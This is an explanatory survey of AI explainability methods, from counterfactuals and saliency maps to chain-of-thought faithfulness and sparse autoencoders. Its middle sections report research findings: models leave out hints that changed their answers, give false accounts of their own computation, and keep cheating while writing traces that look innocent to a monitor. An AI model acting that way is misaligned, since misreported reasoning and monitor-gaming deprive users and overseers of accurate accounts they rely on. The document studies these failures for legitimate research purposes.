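Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that people could use to understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would change the output. For the refused applicant, the problem is to

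minimize dist(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 3

where x is her real application, x′ is a hypothetical one, f is the score and dist measures how different the two applications are. If dist adds up the changes in income and debt, the smallest possible total is 1. An income of 6 with the same debt achieves it, and so does a debt of 2 with the same income. So does any mixture, such as an income of 5.5 and a debt of 2.5. If dist is instead the ordinary straight-line distance on a graph, only the mixture is optimal, at a distance of about 0.71.

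The right distance measure depends on how hard each change is for the loan applicant, so a mathematical argument can't settle the choice. If she could pay off a unit of debt next month but hasn't had a raise in years, the measure should give more weight to changes in income. She also needs to know how long the counterfactual will stay valid, since it could be wrong if the lender retrains the model before she reapplies.

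Attribution does not give her this information. She might conclude from a debt contribution of −3 that she has to clear the whole debt, when paying off a third of it would be enough.

Finding the smallest change is harder in larger models. Many search methods follow the slope of the output, but a decision tree's output changes in jumps and is flat in between. Lučić replaced the jumps with smooth approximations to search collections of trees. Her method found a counterfactual for every case in the datasets she used, and these were closer to the original cases than those from existing methods. For images, the smallest change that alters the label may not be a useful explanation, because it may consist of scattered pixel adjustments that no person would notice.

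### Influential training examples

Training-data attribution examines how the training data shaped the model, whereas the other methods start from the trained model. The most direct approach is to remove one past loan from the data, retrain the model and see whether the applicant's score changes. Repeating this for each of thousands of loans would take thousands of training runs.

A method called TracIn, which Barez and colleagues describe, instead estimates how much each training step on an example changed the result for the case in question. Suppose that partway through training, a model's score was exactly income minus debt, and the next example was a defaulter with an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a target score of 0. The model gave this borrower a score of 1, which was too high by 1. With a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01, training would change the weight on income from 1 to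 0.96 and the weight on debt from −1 to −1.03. The applicant's score would fall from 2 to

0.96 × 5 − 1.03 × 3 = 1.71

so this one defaulter cost her 0.29 points. A borrower with an income of 1, no debt and the same error would have cost her only 0.05. TracIn adds up such effects over the training run, though in practice it uses only a few saved versions of the model and measures the effect on the loss.

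*Influence functions* estimate how the finished model would change if one training example had counted slightly more. The calculation uses a table with a row and a column for every parameter, which is impossible to store for a large network, so engineers approximate it layer by layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, one approximation stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. Another method, *datamodels*, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression to predict the output based on which examples were in each subset.

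Influential examples need not resemble the case on the surface. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that had to translate an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential text was an entertainment article about a singer and actress, with each English sentence followed by a Chinese version. A search of the training data for text about dogs would have missed this article, which presumably mattered because it was a translation rather than because of its topic.

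These estimates are still rough, because approximation errors build up over a training run and the result can vary with the order of the data. Training-data attribution also doesn't describe the model's internal computation. The lender might learn that a particular defaulter's record lowered the applicant's score without learning how the model turns the applicant's income and debt into that score.

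### Testing heatmaps on randomized networks

When the input is an image, an attribution method gives every pixel a number, and software displays the numbers as a heatmap, or saliency map. The simplest maps use the gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. For network A, the gradient is +1 for income and −1 for debt, whoever applies. *Integrated gradients* bring back the baseline:

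Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for input i on the straight line from b to x)

where Aᵢ is the contribution of input i, x is the real input and b is the baseline. For the applicant and a baseline of zero, this again gives +5 and −3.

People tend to judge heatmaps by eye, and a map that highlights the bird in a photograph of a bird seems right. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back. They then compared the heatmaps from before and after. A heatmap that reflects this learning should change when the weights are replaced. They ran the same test on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits or items of clothing.

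The gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. But the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. With integrated gradients, the signs of the contributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of the bird remained visible through several stages.

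The outline remains visible because the formula multiplies the gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. In a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so with a black baseline their contribution is 0 even if the gradients are random. The digit therefore shows up because of the input image, regardless of what the network has learned.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that networks could only memorize them. The networks reproduced the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as relevant. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

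Failing these tests counts less against a particular method than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the randomization on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and differed from those for a random network. When an image contains only one object, almost any method will highlight it, so the maps for trained and random networks are harder to tell apart. The original warning against judging maps by eye still holds. Passing is also a low standard, because a map can depend on the weights without describing their effect correctly.

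### Why attribution methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means unrelated orders. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because the methods rest on different assumptions about things such as baselines and absent inputs. They want researchers to report these assumptions with every attribution.

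The loan example supports them, since every row of the table of baselines was correct. But a person who sees only a bar chart labelled "importance" can't tell which question it was made to answer, and a different question can reverse the chart's practical meaning.

Better reporting would not remove every problem. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, including working out how to get a better result. To see how this can happen, suppose a model's only input is income, and the score equals income up to 4 and 8 − income above that. An applicant with an income of 5 scores 3. With a baseline of zero, any complete method must give income a contribution of +3, because income is the only input, even though earning more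 would lower her score.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a stricter definition of faithfulness that would catch such cases. It requires attribution scores to predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, within a stated tolerance, and it requires those interventions to produce the kinds of inputs found in the training data. The paper argues that gradient methods fail the first condition because the slope at one point does not predict the effect of a larger change. Methods that delete or mask inputs fail the second if the training data contained no masked inputs.

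### Attribution in language models

Choosing which question to ask is even harder with language models, because they produce text one token at a time and each new token becomes an input for the next. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words already written help the model predict "noir", but a person who wants to know where the meaning came from would expect the answer "black".

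To see how much this matters, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a model with about 7 billion parameters, as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens with little or no content 36%. Someone debugging a false statement in a summary might conclude from such figures that the source document had little to do with it. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. When he held the earlier words fixed and attributed the output to the prompt alone, the ranking of the prompt's tokens correlated at only 0.63 with the previous ranking.

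Changes that look purely technical had similar effects. A model's preference for a token can be expressed as a raw score, a probability or the logarithm of that probability. Nguyen attributed all three for the same tokens, and the resulting rankings had correlations of 0.47 to 0.62.

The contributions also did not satisfy completeness. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and that choice can switch abruptly on the path from the baseline to the real input, causing jumps that gradients miss. Even with 200 steps along the path, the contributions typically failed to account for 47% of the change in the output, or 17% when Nguyen kept the choice of sub-networks fixed.

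The rankings were still informative. Nguyen deleted the tokens with the highest attributions first and measured how the output changed. This worked better than deleting tokens in random order for 91% of the outputs he tested. In the reverse test, which restored tokens, the attribution order did better for 78%. Random order is a weak baseline, and the experiment covered only one attribution method and short answers, but it shows that a method can fail to meet its own mathematical standard and still identify tokens that affect the output.

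Comparing rival methods is also difficult. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that two existing tests of faithfulness can compare methods unfairly when the methods' scores have different averages. The paper adjusts the scores so that every method retains the same expected amount of information when the test perturbs the input. The direction of a feature's effect may be harder to get right than its importance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a model. The SHAP values had a correlation of 0.26 with how much a feature mattered, but almost none with whether it raised or lowered the output.

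### The charge of rationalization

Some critics think the trouble goes deeper than unreliable methods. Babic and colleagues call post-hoc explanations "fool's gold" that provides only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give need not be the ones behind the prediction. Rudin's argument that such explanations can't be completely faithful belongs to the same family. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out what he considers the best version of this objection:

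- The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
- It is not perfectly accurate about the original.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts that LIME's simple rules have both faults, but denies that this prevents understanding. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature and amount. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. A more accurate equation exists, but students who learn the simple law still understand something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

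He argues that LIME's distortions serve the same three purposes as these idealizations. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter, as when LIME greys out the parts of a photograph that had little influence, much as the gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. They also focus attention on the patterns people care about. For example, an applicant gains more from learning about the effects of small changes in her income than about those of enormous changes she could never make.

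The comparison refutes the claim that an explanation must copy the original computation, but it doesn't show that any particular explanation is a good idealization. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree, that people can manipulate some of them, and that successful uses may be rare for now. He thinks people should judge these explanations like scientific models, by how well they predict and fit the evidence.

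The analogy is weaker than he allows in one respect. Flagging works in physics because a competent user sees at once that the zero isn't literally true, but a loan applicant doesn't have the training to see this. If LIME used too narrow a neighbourhood and reported zero weight for both income and debt, an engineer would suspect the settings, while the applicant might believe that the lender had ignored her finances.

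### How people explain their own decisions

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* defends simplified explanations by comparing them with the ones people give each other. If a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know its reasons, such as that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban would do so. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human's role, people should normally ask for the same kind of explanation, since brains and neural networks are both too complex for a full account to be useful.

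Zerilli draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. On this approach, the wolf classifier "believes" that snow indicates a wolf. Zerilli means only that this description helps people predict the classifier's behaviour, not that it literally has beliefs. The explanation is enough to show that the classification was unjustified, because snow isn't a property of wolves.

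Zerilli holds that a brief explanation is usually good enough to assess a decision if it predicts what the system will do, including on new inputs, at least as well as human explanations predict human decisions. He admits that local methods will struggle to meet this standard when many inputs matter equally, because a short list of inputs would leave out too much to predict the output. He also accepts that some purposes, such as repairing a malfunction, require a deeper explanation. Sometimes people also need background knowledge to make sense of the system's reason. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, which made sense only to people who knew that hospitals treated patients with asthma more aggressively.

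Zerilli's parity argument is weaker than his emphasis on prediction. People accept brief reasons from a council partly because they have no practical way to test its members on thousands of slightly different proposals. A lender can run a model on thousands of slightly different applications in seconds, so it's reasonable to expect more evidence from the lender. Zerilli also assumes that classifiers and similar predictive models have no motive to deceive. That assumption would need a separate defence for a language model that writes its own explanations.

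### Which distortions mislead

In his theory of understanding, Fleisher takes an explanation to be information about causes, and counts one thing as a cause of another if changing it, while leaving everything else alone, would change the other. This suggests that an idealization can be false in many respects, as long as it is right about the effects of the changes its reader cares about. An applicant cares about changes to her income and debt, so an explanation for her can leave out network A's hidden units. An engineer who planned to disable one of those units would need an explanation that included them.

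An explanation can predict a model's outputs and still fail to meet this standard, as one of Zerilli's own examples shows. In the example, which resembles Rudin's point about COMPAS, the explanation cites race but the model uses only criminal history and age. Zerilli considers the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. It could help someone studying unequal outcomes. But it is wrong about whether the model used race, because the model has no input for race and changing a defendant's recorded race would not change the score.

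An idealization can also mislead if its limits are not stated. "You need an income of 6" is true for the refused applicant as long as her debt stays at 3. If she borrows another unit before she reapplies, she will need 7. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, but the range of a local rule differs from case to case. Whoever provides the rule therefore has to state its range and report how often the rule matched the model on new examples within that range.

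Some explanations are much easier to check than others. The lender can test the counterfactual by entering two applications, one with an income of 6 and one with a debt of 2, and seeing whether network A approves them. Nobody can check the claim that debt contributed −3 until the lender reveals the baseline.

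## When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the lender replaces network A with a language model that reads each application and writes a decision. The applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 asks why it refused her, and it replies, "Because your debt is too high for your income." This is a *self-explanation*, a language model's own verbal account of why it gave an answer. It sounds like a user-level explanation because it is in plain English and hints at what she could do next. It is also about one particular output, and many people would take it as a report of what happened inside the model.

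The reply has the same wording on each reading, but each reading needs different evidence. The reply is good advice if paying off debt would get her the loan. It correctly explains the refusal if a lower debt would have changed this decision. It correctly reports the model's internal computation only if something in the model compared her debt with her income.

### Reasoning before the answer and reasons given afterwards

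Many language models write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model typically writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, then adds the three sides to get 30. Since a language model's earlier words are inputs for its later ones, this working can help cause the answer. A reason the model gives afterwards can't have caused the answer, though it might still describe the cause correctly.

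In a well-known example, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. One part of the model calculated the sum, while another used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. Barez and colleagues count this as a failure of chain-of-thought reasoning. But the model gave its description after the answer, so the example is poor evidence about reasoning that models write before answering.

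A trace can be misleading too, even if it helps cause the answer. A model might write that the triangle's third side is 16 and then, without comment, use 13 to work out the perimeter. The answer of 30 would be right, but anyone who followed the written steps would get 33.

### Three ways to test faithfulness

Researchers usually test self-explanations by changing something and watching what happens. The most common test inserts a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used multiple-choice questions, including one about which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. A model that normally gives the correct answer, Mississippian, sees the question again with a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam. If it switches to Hohokam, a second language model judges whether the trace attributes the switch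 to the professor. One response passed because it found Mississippian the better fit but deferred to the professor. Another failed because it simply asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the mounds. The result is

mention rate = (switched answers whose trace credits the hint) ÷ (all switched answers)

Only changed answers count. Without a hint, models switch answers about 1% to 5% of the time for no clear reason, compared with roughly 10% to 30% with one, so a few of the apparent omissions are probably due to chance.

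A second test is to delete or alter a step in the trace. When researchers removed "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's working for √144, the model still answered 12, which suggests that the step had little effect. Barez and colleagues point out two problems with this test. A model may have several ways to reach an answer, so it may use another when one is unavailable. A trace with a missing step may also be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer may be due only to the unusual text.

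The third test checks a prediction based on the stated reason. If the model gives the applicant's debt as its reason, the lender can resubmit her application with a lower debt and see whether the decision changes. As with the clinic's chatbot, a single comparison is weak evidence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that even removing a comma can change a language model's answer.

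Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to meet four conditions: its steps must affect the answer, the answer must really depend on the stated reasoning, the trace must include every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. A deletion test mainly checks the first condition, and a hint test mostly checks the second and third. The fourth seems out of place, since a trace can faithfully report a bad argument. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

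### How often models mention a hint

Chua and Evans reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 only 7%, figures that Barez and colleagues cite. The two models share the same base, but R1 had further training that mainly rewarded correct final answers, and it learned to write long traces that include expressions of doubt and backtracking. Models trained this way are called reasoning models.

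Both figures are for the professor's opinion alone. R1 credited other hints much less often.

| Hint | How often DeepSeek-R1 credited it |
|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 34% |
| A black square next to one option, after examples in which it marked the correct one | 25% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 6% |
| A user's reply of "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | Near 0% |

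Barez and colleagues therefore understate their case when they write that reasoning models left out hints in roughly 40% of test cases. That figure is true of one model and one hint. R1 left out the black square hint three times in four. The comparison between reasoning models and the others is more robust. The three reasoning models in the study credited the professor 47% to 68% of the time, while the highest rate among the other models was 13%.

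Chua and Evans suspect that this gap comes from training. Developers of older models usually rewarded the whole response according to human preferences, and people may prefer a confident argument to an admission that the model copied a professor. To test this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it strongly favoured those that didn't mention the hint. The evidence is indirect because they had no access to the reward systems developers actually used.

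*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words that acknowledged the hint. Such words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. The applicant would probably see only the final answer. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of what is in the trace.

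These percentages depend on how they are measured. In a companion paper, Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 traces, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave the user's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chen and colleagues had earlier measured R1's rate at 39%, but they used different hints and a different judge, so their result doesn't contradict the 59%.

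The strongest commercial models are harder to test. Recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than their predecessors, which leaves fewer cases to judge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also tend to release only a summary of a trace, which may omit a hint that the full trace mentioned. In some cases, hints still change these models' answers without appearing in the text outsiders can read.

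Many researchers rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, written between April 2024 and June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses unfaithful traces with incomplete ones. A language model does many calculations in parallel, so any account in ordinary sentences must omit most of them. The hint test classed at least 80% of traces from three small models as unfaithful, but many of those traces passed other tests. Another method makes a model unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For two of the models, at least half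 of the traces this method could examine usually contained a step that affected the answer.

They also generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces for one of Google's Gemma models. They take the rise as a sign that the traces had been incomplete, arguing that truly unfaithful explanations would not improve with more attempts.

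This inference is weak. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

even though nine traces out of ten still leave it out. The rate would stay flat only if the model almost never mentioned the hint, as happened with black squares and with answers hidden in the question's metadata. And someone who asks a model a question normally gets one trace, not the best of 16.

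Their other, better argument is that a hint can change the answer by changing what the model writes in its trace, even if the trace never mentions the hint. In the example about mound builders, the professor's opinion may have led the model to write that the Hohokam were associated with the mounds, and that sentence may have led it to choose Hohokam. If so, the trace was a cause of the answer and not merely a rationalization of a choice already made. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of the effect of unmentioned hints did come through the trace.

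The 2026 version of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* claims only that a missing hint does not by itself prove a trace unfaithful, which is right. But the hint test counts only cases in which the hint apparently changed the answer, so a trace that omits the hint leaves out what a person would need to know to understand the change. Suppose a loan officer had typed "I'd say no to this one" at the top of the applicant's file, and this had tipped the model towards refusal. A trace that discussed only her debt might describe a real part of the cause, but it would lead her to contest the model's assessment of her debt instead of the officer's comment.

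*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends thinking of a trace less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad that helps with memory and planning. On tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps, the scratchpad may contain much of what an overseer needs to see. Barez and colleagues accept that traces have exposed models cheating on real tasks, but add that when developers rewarded models for traces that looked innocent to a monitor, the models learned to write such traces and kept cheating.

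Examining a model's activations as well as its text may help catch some unfaithful traces. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated a model's activations into words and used them to detect unfaithful traces considerably more accurately than a language model that only read the traces.

### Explanations, arguments or neither

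In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that self-explanations are not explanations. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no record of the parameters, activations or training data behind the first answer, so Sarkar considers it theoretically impossible for the new text to reflect them. He calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they claim to explain. He proposes that chatbots reply that they cannot explain their own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

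He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it assured them they were. The story is a good warning against trusting a confident chatbot, but the lawyers had asked about the law, not about how ChatGPT worked. Even a model that could report its own activations perfectly could have been wrong about which cases exist.

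Sarkar holds that it makes no difference if the user requests the answer and the explanation together. This is harder to accept when the reasoning comes before the answer, since the answer can then depend on it. His argument is stronger for reasons given after the answer, but it shows only that the model has no record to consult. The same parameters produce the answer and the explanation, and training might still teach a model to describe its own tendencies correctly.

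Herrewijnen and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they are *actionable*, meaning they help people make better decisions and act on them. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the choice to the doctor. A language model could also put the output of a more reliable explanation method into plain words, with a check that the rewording hasn't distorted that output.

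The paper states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that being actionable complements faithfulness without replacing it. Yet it also describes self-explanations as questionably faithful but highly actionable, which can make its proposal sound like a way around the problem of faithfulness. These statements are easier to reconcile once the action is specified. A doctor who reads that a scan shows a shadow on the left lung can look at the scan, and it doesn't matter whether the shadow influenced the model. But if the loan applicant pays off some of her debt because the model's explanation cited it, she is relying on a claim about the model, and she will have wasted her effort if the claim is false.

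### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't explain themselves faithfully by default, developers could try to train them to do so. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) did this with two models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted a word or an opinion into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. In one example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan did it to be helpful or to take credit. Adding that Jordan "secretly" stayed late might change the answer. A faithful explanation should mention the word if it does and leave it out if it doesn't.

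They first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between the models' replies and the truth rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when asked to explain an answer, these models usually didn't mention the influences they had learned to detect.

The researchers then rewarded explanations directly, giving 1 point for mentioning an influential insertion or omitting one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near 0 to as high as 0.66. If half of the insertions were influential and the model mentioned half of all insertions, a correlation of 0.66 would mean that its explanations correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion about 83% of the time.

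The skill carried over to new sets of questions but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama, trained on inserted words, reached a correlation of only 0.18 on inserted opinions. The skill didn't transfer from opinions to words, and for Qwen it didn't transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which insertions were influential only before training, so part of the improvement may have come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels. They also counted mentions by searching for the inserted word, so an explanation that mentioned the word only to dismiss it would presumably count. Because the models wrote their explanations after the answer, the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning traces.

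In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models about their internals as well. In one task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed to Italy. In another, they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question and recorded how the model's answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions for Qwen3-8B.

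| Model making the predictions | Replaced activations | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although removing it changed the answer in about half. The trained copy's success counts against Sarkar's claim of impossibility. He accepts LIME's output as a genuine explanation, and LIME also works by altering inputs and observing how the output changes. A language model that correctly predicts such a change gives the same kind of information.

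Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings, because a copy of Qwen predicted Qwen better than Llama did. Another of their results suggests that being similar to the model being explained matters more than being the same model. When they trained models to describe what individual features inside Llama-3.1-8B responded to, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself.

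They also note that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because training changes the copy, which then describes the original model rather than itself. The copy answers narrow questions about one intervention at a time, whereas the applicant wants to know which of many possible factors led to the decision to refuse her. It also learns from the results of existing interpretability methods, so it can pick up their mistakes. Li and colleagues recommend using its descriptions for quick access to a model's internals, and checking them against experiments on the model when the stakes are high.

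## Explaining internal computation

Li and colleagues had to run experiments on the original language model to find out whether a trained copy had described it correctly. Such experiments are central to mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by identifying its internal parts and testing their causal roles. Researchers choose which parts to describe, work out what each part represents and trace how the parts affect one another. Then they change some of the parts and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

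The last step is necessary because models with the same outputs can work differently. Networks A and B give every applicant the same score. However, setting h2 to zero leaves the refused applicant's score at 2 in network A but raises it to 5 in network B, where h1 and h2 are her income and debt. Setting h2 to zero is an *ablation*, an intervention that removes a part of a model to see what it was doing.

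The result of an ablation depends on the case and on which output one measures. For someone with an income of 3 and a debt of 5, removing h2 from network A raises the score from −2 to 0, but the decision is still a refusal. Removing h2 never changes network A's decisions, because h2 is above zero only when debt exceeds income, and network A refuses all of those applicants anyway. So h2 is needed to explain network A's scores but not its decisions.

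### Features and superposition

The hidden units of network A are easy to describe because each has a clear meaning. In large networks, many units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons, and more formally as directions in a network's activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across the units of a layer, such as one unit's activation rising while another's falls by half as much.

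People use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for what that pattern represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends the philosophical terms *vehicle* for the pattern and *content* for what it represents. If a direction is active when a model reads about the Golden Gate Bridge, the direction is the vehicle and the bridge is the content. Researchers who find a vehicle still have to establish its content.

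A leading explanation for polysemantic units is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by letting the patterns overlap. Suppose that a layer has only two units and has to represent three features. It could give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−½, √3/2)

d3 = (−½, −√3/2)

A later unit can measure a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, their measurements are only ½ each. If all three are present equally, they cancel and the activations are (0, 0).

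Superposition therefore works well when few features are present at once. Text plausibly meets this condition, since most sentences about Texas are not also about knitting. But nobody could label the first unit by itself, because all three features change its activation.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that searches for such directions. It turns a layer's activations h into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

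f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned numbers, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In its simplest form, training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its size. Engineers also fix the length of each direction so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

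In the two-unit layer, the activations (1, 0) equal both d1 and 2d1 + d2 + d3. Both descriptions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training pushes toward the one with a single feature.

However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this objective does not reward features for being meaningful to people. A person or a language model labels a feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active and naming what they have in common. Researchers can test a label by using it to predict where else the feature will be active, but a label can pass this test by naming something that is only correlated with what the feature represents. If every photograph of snow also contained a wolf, "snow" and "wolf" would predict a feature's activity equally well.

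The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder, because larger ones tend to split a general feature into several specific ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found this with a related method in *Circuit Tracing*. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs where both should activate. A text about New York could activate both a "New York" feature and a "US city" feature, but a single "New York" feature that also encodes being a US city can represent the same information with fewer active features. The "US city" feature then represents something like US cities except New York.

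### Information a model contains and information it uses

A *probe* is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about that property. A probe for debt would work perfectly on network B, because h2 is the debt. It would fail on network A, where an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 produces the same activations, 2 and 0, as one with an income of 10 and a debt of 8.

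Research with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, and found many kinds of information in activations, such as the length of a sentence or the grammatical role of a word. But a network may contain information that it never uses. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit to network B that copies the applicant's age, and gives it a weight of zero in the score. A probe would recover every applicant's age from the hidden units, and a regulator who saw only this result might suspect age discrimination, even though changing the unit's value could not alter anyone's score.

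Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out what it uses. Ablation is the simplest intervention, but it can force a unit to a value it would rarely or never take in normal use. *Activation patching* avoids this by running the model on two inputs and copying selected activations from one run into the other, as Li and colleagues did with Paris and Rome. The table shows the refused applicant's score after copying activations from the run of an approved applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 2.

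| Activations copied from the approved applicant | Score in network A | Score in network B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| h1 only | 6 | 5 |
| h2 only | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Copying h2 is enough to get the applicant a loan from network B, because it replaces her debt of 3 with a debt of 2. It has no effect in network A, where h2 is zero for both applicants. But h2 does affect network A's score for anyone whose debt exceeds their income, so a null result applies only to the inputs the researchers compared.

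### Tracing a circuit

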